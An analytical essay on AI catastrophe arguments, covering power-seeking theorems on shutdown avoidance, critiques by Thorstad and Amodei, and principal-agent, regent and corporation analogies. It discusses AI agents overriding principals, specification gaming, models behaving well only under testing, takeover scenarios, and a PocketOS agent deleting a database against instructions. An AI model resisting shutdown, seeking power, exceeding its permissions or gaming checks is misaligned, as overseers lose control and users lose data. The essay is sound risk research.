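Soares more usefully suggests writing the case for survival as a chain as well. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes it seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions would give only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, which is fair, but the exercise is still a good check. If one chain gives a low probability of catastrophe and the other gives a low probability of survival,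 at least one set of answers is wrong.

One of their disagreements is directly relevant to the superforecasters' 5 percent estimate for disempowerment. Soares doubts that many AI failures will cost at least a trillion dollars without killing everyone, because an AI system's abilities could pass very quickly through the range where such failures are possible. If one did occur, he expects that society would waste the warning. He argues that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he didn't expect governments to stop even the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

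Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling, but cited the strong public reaction to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as counterexamples. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, he would expect research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but thought such a specific outcome was unlikely. A figure as low as 5 percent makes sense only if large failures usually come well before a takeover and people then act on them.

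### From an incentive to a catastrophe

Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that those premises need a much stronger claim than the usual one. Power may be useful for many goals, but agents with those goals won't necessarily pursue it, because they may care about other things. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents that do pursue power may not want much of it, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

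The argument needs a claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent could do this because it saw little wrong with disempowering people, or because it wanted something else enough to do it anyway. Ordinary misalignment isn't enough, because a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example by slightly overvaluing situations in which people drink green tea.

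The usual evidence for serious misalignment comes from training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean far better. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

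That answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task, with real tools and an obstacle in its way. The PocketOS agent could describe the checks it had skipped, but only after it had deleted the database. Still, none of the standard training failures involves anything close to an agent that would disempower humanity to reach its goal, and Thorstad is right that the argument needs something more to connect the two.

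### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to fill this gap in the argument with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies idealised agents in a Markov decision process, a simple model of choice over time. The model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

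They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take many possible reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent could do from a given state on average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer influence it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move once to another state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

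A small example shows why such agents tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off for good, or it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will choose the outcome worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and in 18 of them a room is worth 4. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the possible assignments. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 percent.

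Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. Under certain conditions, if the options one action leads to include a copy of the options a second action leads to, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. The result doesn't depend on the agent having a survival instinct or any other human trait.

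The theorems cover optimal policies in finite models, but real AI systems rarely learn optimal policies and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than picking one at random.

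### Thorstad's case against the theorems

Thorstad objects that the theorems don't explain why an agent would try to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown only helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying. An agent with harmless or kind goals could also seek power in the theorems' sense, since one that wants to save the whales will want to be in a good position to save them. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

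His next objection uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the single shutdown state in the three-room example is replaced with 97 connected states, where the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. Thorstad calls these states Dreamland, and an agent that enters can never leave. The best reward now falls in Dreamland in 97 percent of the possible assignments, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

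The most damaging objection concerns where an agent's values come from. Shuffling the rewards shows what an agent would do if it had different values, but its actual values come from training, which doesn't choose them at random. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would lead him to prefer one of the many crimes he could commit against her, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random.

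Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already criticised an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever this brings a net gain, and strips a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, remarking that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The model assumes a weight for how much the agent cares about the region where people live, but gives no reason to think that designers would set it low. Thorstad also objects that such models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. The 2026 paper adds the criticism of the informal case for misalignment.

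The objection about values succeeds against the theorems, but it assumes that training is good enough to instil the right values, which contradicts the alignment difficulty premise. The number of bad reward functions hardly matters if developers can reliably teach an agent to care about people. If they can't, the theorems give some reason to worry about agents whose values are left to chance. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how well training works, which the theorems don't model.

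*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid counting possible goals. It replies to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards certain choices and might not make them. The paper argues that any goal that takes time to achieve is worse served if someone shuts the agent down before it finishes. This follows from the goal itself, however many other goals are like it. The argument avoids both Dreamland and the shuffled values, but it assumes that the agent counts an early shutdown as a loss. The paper also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. An agent might prefer to keep running and still give way when someone asks it to stop, so the argument doesn't prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

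### Amodei's objection

Amodei thinks that AI could destroy humanity but rejects the claim that power-seeking makes this inevitable, or even probable. By his account, pessimists argue that a model learns in training that gaining power helps with many tasks, and then applies that lesson to the real world. He calls this a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that pessimists have mistaken for definitive proof. In more than a decade of work on AI systems, he has often seen neat stories about their behaviour turn out to be wrong.

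In a response to critics of their own work in AI, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. They say they expected evidence but found vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies.

According to Amodei, the pessimists' argument rests on an unstated assumption that an AI model pursues only one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these personas and seldom creates a new goal from scratch. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out its own method and conclude that it should seize power.

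Amodei finds a more modest argument convincing. AI models already behave in strange ways for many different reasons. As they become more capable, some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. He gives several examples of how it could happen:

- A model absorbs science fiction about machines that rebel and comes to expect the same of itself.
- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, for instance by deciding that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals.
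- It concludes that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players.
- It develops a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person.
- It simply likes power, as some people do, whether or not power helps with anything else.

Most of these routes involve no reasoning from a goal to the usefulness of power, so the objections to the theorems don't apply to them. They also add to the danger that Carlsmith tried to measure, since a model that tried to kill everyone because of a delusion might not fit his premises. But a long list of possible routes doesn't show how likely any of them is, and Amodei gives no figure.

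He explains why the usual safeguards might miss them. Companies train their systems in similar ways, often from a small number of base models. Many systems could therefore fail together, and there might be no well-behaved ones to stop the others. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only until the test is over.

Amodei's objection is strongest against people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who gave the alignment difficulty premise only a 40 percent chance of being true and never claimed to have proof.

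Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of attacking a position that the pessimists don't hold. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. Yudkowsky says writers use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because it is simple to explain, but a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would need the same steel. Mowshowitz adds that an agent unsure of its final goal has even more reason to want power, since power will be useful whatever the goal turns out to be. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, who says Amodei has reversed the burden of proof by asking for definitive evidence of danger when the developer should have to show that the project is safe.

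Yudkowsky is right that adding more goals doesn't make an agent safe. Its safety depends on whether one of its motives rules out certain ways of achieving the others, as Thorstad's respect for the law rules out robbing a bank. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety from AI systems' motives will come from this kind of refusal to go rogue. On that view, AI systems can be safe without sharing people's hopes for the distant future or having especially human motives.

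Mowshowitz sees the messy psychology of present models as a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear if those limitations do. He also faults Amodei for concentrating on systems somewhat more capable than people, arguing that such systems would quickly build far better ones. The two sides differ mainly on this point, and studies of current models can't settle it. A coding agent can understand that more computing power would help it finish a program and still just write the program, because training has shaped it to write programs. Whether a far more capable system would do the same is unknown.

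Refusals would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose an AI system turned down each opportunity to go rogue with 99.99 percent probability, independently of the others. Over 10,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 63 percent. Most single failures would do limited damage, as at PocketOS, and people could repair it. But the damage would be much harder to repair if many copies of the same model failed at the same time for the same reason.

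## The comparison with employees, regents and other agents

People have long delegated work to agents with interests of their own, such as managers hired by owners and regents who rule for child monarchs. If AI systems are one more kind of agent, this experience might help to show how dangerous they will be, which neither studies of current models nor theorems about optimal policies can settle. Some writers find the comparison reassuring because most employees don't ruin their employers, while others point to the regents who took the throne.

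### When an analogy is evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are very weak evidence of life, because Reid had no reason to think that any of them produces life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with two columns, one for each case. The rows show what the two cases share, and each column shows what causes what within one case, which is the information Reid's argument mostly lacked.

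Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha later proposed a looser version, which requires a clear connection between the similarities and the inferred feature in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection in the new case. The looser version is better, because Hesse's would have ruled out some good predictions, such as Benjamin Franklin's in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin had a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, but he knew of no cause connecting them to a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal.

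Anyone who offers an analogy for AI should name the shared features and the differences, and show that the shared features cause the outcome. Counting similarities isn't enough. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life harder, so the closer resemblance doesn't make life on Mars more likely today than it was then.

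Some analogies only show that an idea deserves investigation, and Franklin ended his list by asking for an experiment. Others are supposed to show how probable something is, which takes much more evidence. In arguments about AI, people often offer an analogy as a reason to investigate, but their listeners take it as evidence of how probable something is.

### The manager's bonus

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

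Suppose an owner hires a manager to run a project that pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Hard work costs the manager 10 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. If the owner could watch the manager, the owner would pay 10 for hard work and nothing for idleness, and would keep 70 of the expected 80.

But the owner sees only the result, and so has to offer a bonus, b, for success. The manager will work hard only if

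0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 25.

A bonus of 25, paid 80 percent of the time, averages 20. Of this, 10 covers the cost of the manager's effort. The other 10 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond its costs because the principal cannot fully observe or control it. The owner keeps 60 on average, which is less than the 70 it would keep if it paid only for the effort, but more than the 40 an idle manager would bring in for no pay.

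The manager earns this rent partly because they have no money to lose. If they did, the owner could pay them 15 for success and fine them 10 for failure, and they would work just as hard for an average of 10, with no rent. The owner could also sell them the whole project for 70.

The table shows how the smallest sufficient bonus changes with the assumptions.

| Version of the case | Bonus | Expected pay | Agency rent | Left for the owner |
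|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| An idle manager succeeds 60% of the time | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Effort costs the manager only 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| Payoff and effort cost both double | 50 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| The manager has a 30% chance of seizing the project | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The rent triples when the result reveals less about effort, but the owner can then offer no bonus and take the 60 that an idle manager brings in. A more skilful manager costs less. Doubling the size of the project doubles both the rent and the owner's share.

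In all but the last version, the manager can only work or idle. The owner keeps the project whatever happens, and a court enforces the contract. The rent stays small mainly because of these assumptions. Suppose the manager can try to seize the project, which would be worth 100 to them, and loses nothing if the attempt fails. Honest work earns a rent of 10, so seizure is the better choice if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, the owner has to double the bonus to keep the manager honest. At 70 percent, the bonus would have to be the full 100, which leaves the owner with nothing. With the original bonus, a penalty of 100 for a failed attempt would raise the threshold from 10 to 55 percent. A manager who could rewrite the contract would be as dangerous as one who could seize the project, since they could set their own bonus.

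### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes AI systems that gain influence through the work people give them. He thinks a catastrophe probably won't begin with a malicious machine taking everyone by surprise.

Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing many messages, but it can't use the same method to learn whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. As AI systems take over more decisions, companies could pursue profit by manipulating customers, and police forces could reduce complaints by suppressing them. People could get richer for a while, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

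Christiano also expects training could produce systems that want influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training, because good performance is how it gets more influence. After release it would make money for its owners and give sensible advice, and people would hand it more work. Many of these systems might then stop cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, at a point when people could no longer recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

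He remarks that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this comparison counts against the forecast. In his view, losses from delegation should grow roughly in line with the value of the work, as in the doubled project. For people to end up worse off, let alone ruined, rents would have to grow far faster than that, and Hanson knows of nothing in the large academic literature to suggest they would.

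Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents they derive are modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that more capable candidates would leave the child worse off. He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

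The project example supports Hanson up to a point, since the more skilful manager left the owner better off. But the manager could only work or idle, so greater intelligence couldn't make the manager more dangerous. A comment on a later reply to Hanson similarly argues that models of perfectly rational agents can't show what happens as agents get smarter, and that these models probably allow agents very few actions. Some of Hanson's own risk factors may also be worse for AI. For example, thousands of copies of one model could probably coordinate more easily than a firm's employees, so "all else equal" may not describe the situation people will face.

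### What economists have left out of their models

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson checked Hanson's claim with economists and with Christiano for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano told them his forecast doesn't depend on huge agency rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich, and humanity would share the world with a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

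In the original project, the owner gets 60 of the net gain of 70 and the manager gets 10. If every manager were an AI system that saved its rent, and owners saved their gains too, AI systems would eventually hold a seventh of the new wealth, even though every owner had profited from every contract. The rent could also be computing power that a system uses for its own purposes. The model doesn't cover what the systems later do with these resources. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, that loss isn't an agency rent.

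So Hanson's evidence doesn't contradict Christiano's forecast, although the size of the rents still matters to the forecast. *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (Biais and Landier, 2020) shows that more complex tasks bring larger rents and that competition between agents limits them. AI could raise rents, because its work may become harder to check. It could also lower them, because AI is easy to copy, so an owner could hold an auction and hire whichever system demanded the smallest rent. An auction would help less if all the bidders were copies of one model with the same hidden fault.

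Carlier and Davidson think the literature is even less useful for understanding a sudden takeover by a single system. In nearly all the standard models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate. Its principal rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas, but it finds a chemical reaction that also reduces carbon dioxide and indirectly kills everyone. Garrett said that such a model would be easy to write, and that economists may pay little attention to the problem because the conclusion follows so immediately.

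Models in which the principal is less capable than the agent are also rare. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm exploiting its customers' mistakes.

In Hanson's defense, real employers often fail to foresee what their employees could do, and if this regularly ruined them, economists would have had good reason to study it. Economists' lack of interest is therefore some evidence that delegation between people is fairly safe. It is much weaker evidence about agents far more capable than their principals, because employers have never had such agents.

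Carlier and Davidson also expect people to stop using AI systems if they can't enforce agreements with them. An owner who knew that a manager had a 70 percent chance of seizing the project would look for someone else. But the owner has to find out in time and still be able to manage without the agent, which a company that had let its engineers go could not do.

### Regents and viziers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's imaginary monarch with historical examples in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His protector, the future Richard III, deposed him within three months and probably had him killed. In China, Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest, although he was an adult by then. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand,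 reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

Armstrong argues that economists mostly study places where institutions are strong and someone punishes the worst betrayals. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems too. Armstrong doesn't think people can count on this, but treats it as a separate question.

A reader objected that Armstrong had selected only the disasters. To show that a gap in ability is dangerous, he would need to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. Neither side gave rates. Armstrong points out that advisers have overthrown many adult emperors, kings and tsars, which suggests that a weak hold on power matters at least as much as a ruler's age. He replied that he only wanted examples of a failure that economists tend to leave out. The cases show that this failure happens,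 but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

A regent and a powerful AI system might both have a principal who cannot overrule them, with no authority above both agent and principal to enforce the arrangement. Those features helped cause the depositions. But regents also had ambitions and family claims of their own (Richard was the king's uncle), while an AI system's aims come from training. The regents show what an agent with a motive can do when nobody can stop it, but the argument still needs a separate reason to think that AI systems would have the motive.

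Political economists have studied the risk from able subordinates more systematically. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, model a dictator who chooses a vizier, or chief minister. A more competent vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart, which makes him a riskier subordinate. Weak rulers protect themselves by hiring mediocre but loyal people. Threats of punishment have limited use because the ruler can carry them out only if he survives. The penalty in the project example has the same weakness, since it deters a manager who expects to fail much more than one who expects to win.

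In at least one principal-agent model, published well before this exchange, more capable agents are more dangerous. The model doesn't predict ruin, though, because the dictator sees the danger and accepts somewhat less competent agents to avoid it. A company would find it hard to do the same if its rivals all used the most capable AI available.

Dictators face a similar dilemma with their armies, since soldiers strong enough to defeat a rebellion could also overthrow the ruler. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have less reason to save the ruler. The risk of a coup is secondary. If the same is true of AI, an agent's dependence on its principal could matter as much as its intelligence. An AI system that expected to keep running no matter who was in charge would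 have little reason to protect the people it worked for.

### Contracts with gaps

An agent with no ambition can also do harm if the principal left something out of its instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward used to train an AI system to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

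Designers of AI systems have the same difficulties. They can't think of everything, specifying more detail costs money, and they don't know how to turn some of the things they care about into a reward. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Economists know this problem from jobs that are only partly measurable. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, and paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults. The best contract may therefore reward the measurable part of a job less, or not at all. By the same reasoning, designers might reward a self-driving car less for speed so that it also learns to make room for other drivers. Christiano's worry about easily measured goals is this problem on the scale of a whole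 society. The analogy with employees passes the test comfortably here, because rewarding only the measurable part of a task causes the failure in both cases, whatever other goals the agent has.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more interested in what people do when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because human contracts also have implied terms. Breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A list of rules wouldn't fix this, since the right action depends on circumstances, such as whether the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment or the vase is sacred. AI systems would need a way to consult the norms around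 them, as the worker does.

Language models have since learned much about such norms from human writing, and a current one would know to avoid breaking the vase. But the worker also has reasons to follow the norms. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite an explicit instruction against destructive commands, and it had no wages, reputation or liberty to lose. The main weakness of the comparison with employees is that AI agents don't face these penalties, so training has to make them comply instead.

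The most important difference in AI's favour is that employees arrive with interests of their own, whereas designers choose an AI system's goals, so in principle its goals match theirs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system can then earn a high reward at their expense. A company that buys access to a finished model also has much less say over the model's goals than the developer does. Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment under Hanson's post, found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are long out of date, but many companies now use agents that someone else trained.

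Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that they are speculating about the further problems raised by systems able to resist correction. An employer who wants to change a contract usually has to pay the employee to agree, and people might similarly have to "buy out" an AI system before it accepted a new goal. The two also suggest treating an AI system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, because a well-aligned system loses less when it is overruled. But a clever system could exploit this by asking only about decisions on which it already agreed with people.

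### Spies inside the organisation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", would rely mainly on the methods of ordinary computer security. They recommend audits, monitoring, and least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. Against phishing, for example, they would use email filters and browser warnings rather than try to build an AI model that can never write a deceptive email.

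The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that ordinary security relies on three simplifying assumptions:

- Defenders know who some of their friends and enemies are. Nobody worries that Gmail's spam filter is plotting against them.
- Attackers spend less on any one victim than a hostile state could.
- Hackers may avoid arrest, but they can't escape or transform the legal order altogether.

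Intelligence services can't make the first two assumptions. The CIA has to consider whether some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is, so it cares about loyalty as well as access. The AI Futures Project argues that a hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions, so developers should focus on not creating one. It accepts that monitoring and restrictions are useful while AI systems remain close to human ability, because they allow time to find better solutions.

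A misaligned AI agent and a spy would share legitimate access, hidden aims and the ability to behave well under inspection. These features make a spy dangerous, and they would make the AI agent dangerous in the same way. But the analogy assumes that the agent has hidden aims. Intelligence services know that foreign governments recruit their employees because they have caught some of those recruits, and because they recruit foreign officials themselves. The analogy gives no similar reason to expect an AI system to be disloyal.

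Defending against a disloyal model also differs from defending against a spy. A developer can put a model through a thousand staged temptations and erase its memory after each one, which an agency can't do with an officer, though the results mean less if the model recognises the staging. A spy usually works among loyal colleagues who may notice something odd, but a company that runs hundreds of copies of one disloyal model may be relying on some of those copies to watch the others.

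In practice the two approaches overlap. Intelligence services also apply least privilege, limiting each officer to the secrets the job requires. A company could restrict its agent's credentials and keep separate backups without deciding whether the agent is a faulty tool or a potential traitor. The distinction matters more when the company considers giving the agent wider access after a year without incident. That record is good evidence about a tool doing the same work under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence about an agent that might be behaving well only until it gets that access.

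## The comparison with corporations, states and bureaucracies

Employees and regents are individuals, but people also delegate a great deal to organisations. Shareholders rely on companies, for example, and citizens rely on governments. These organisations outlive their members and do things that no member could do alone. They can also work against the people they should serve, as when a drug company hides a medicine's dangers from patients.

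Some writers conclude that humanity has long lived with powerful artificial agents. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this of both states and companies. It points out that they can outthink the smartest individual, may in principle live forever, and have enslaved and murdered millions of people. Calling them "superintelligent" would still be too strong. Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, better thinking and the combination of many minds. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies come closest to the third, but Bostrom reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

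### One comparison, two opposite conclusions

*The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) uses the comparison as a warning. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's idea that corporations are "slow AIs" and says people have given them one overriding command, to increase profits and shareholder value. He gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors. The company was eventually penalized, but the opioid epidemic continued.

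Purdue's human executives and board could have stopped it. O'Reilly attributes such failures to how companies pay these people, because stock options give them a personal interest in the same profits they should sometimes restrain. AI developers are companies too, so O'Reilly expects their systems to inherit the same objectives, and wants governments to require registration, disclosure and audits for powerful models, much as they do for public companies.

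Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reduces the usual argument for an AI catastrophe to three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. Their goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future.

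Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies pursue goals, because that makes them useful to their owners. Nobody knows how to write a corporate goal that includes everything people care about. A company that maximises revenue may be useful for a while, then become strong enough to pursue revenue in ways that harm society. Companies can also do far more than any individual, so they should be able to accumulate power until they control the future. If this reasoning were sound, corporations should have destroyed humanity by now or be well on the way to it. Grace thinks the argument proves too much, because corporations have instead caused serious problems that people have more or less kept under control.

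O'Reilly and Grace could both be right. AI systems might cause one disaster after another on the scale of the opioid epidemic without ever threatening humanity's survival. Whether the harm would stay at that scale depends on what has restrained corporations and whether it would also restrain AI. Grace expects critics to reply that corporations consist of people, or aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous, and reasonably answers that the argument about AI should then mention those things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's older Arbital article, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, largely does this by listing the differences in detail.

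### Divided goals

The premise about goal-directedness is only partly true of corporations, because their members have goals of their own. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prison. Yudkowsky points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit. Companies don't consistently pursue even their own survival, because their executives are sometimes lazy. Stock options bring managers' goals closer to the company's, which is why O'Reilly objects to them.

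Yudkowsky's Arbital article contrasts this with an AI system that could run ever more copies of itself, all perfectly coordinated. Current systems fall well short of that. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of nine agents saw the same record and tended to make the same choice, though they would have completed more jobs by splitting up. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Different numbers also helped Google's Gemini, while Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever the prompt contained.

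Copies of a model don't automatically work well together. Better training and management could change this, and developers have a commercial reason to work on both. Using models from different developers, under different owners, would help keep AI systems divided.

### People who can refuse

Profit and human welfare are different goals, but a company needs workers, managers and customers. Yudkowsky accepts that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, but even their staff would object if the company tried to turn them into paperclips. A company's behaviour therefore stays within some human limits, however badly its owners chose its objective. A reply to *What’s the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* adds that states and corporations have no incentive to get rid of the people they rely on, while advanced AI might not need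 people at all.

Current AI systems still need people to build their chips and supply their electricity but, unlike a company, they don't need someone's consent for each action. A manager who wants to destroy a customer's records usually has to do it personally or find a willing employee. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database without needing anyone to agree. Companies can restore part of this check by requiring human approval for the most damaging actions, though this gives up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

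The difference could also disappear because companies stop needing people. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers automating corporations as well as their workers. It imagines an economy like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources to mine. The author admits that this is weird and probably goes too far. But far less automation than this would weaken Grace's objection. A company with automated management and production would have hardly anyone who could refuse an order, and a person who controlled it would need far fewer accomplices to misuse it. The good record of companies staffed by people would then provide little reassurance about automated ones.

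### Speed and skill

Whether an agent could take control depends on how much more capable it is than everyone else. Combining people helps enormously with some tasks and hardly at all with others. Thousands of Boeing engineers working together can design a far better airliner than any one of them could alone. But Yudkowsky thinks that in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go little better than its strongest player. He also cites chess champion Garry Kasparov's victory over a team drawn from the rest of the world. Corporate strategy seems more like Go than airliner design, so companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

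In a simple model, the benefits of adding people shrink quickly. Suppose each employee proposes a plan, plan quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always picks the best plan. The chosen plan scores about 123 on average with ten employees, 149 with a thousand, and only 173 with a million. Real companies do worse, because their employees tend to have similar ideas and their managers don't always recognise the best one. Copies of an AI model have the same problem, but a developer can raise the average by replacing the model with a better one.

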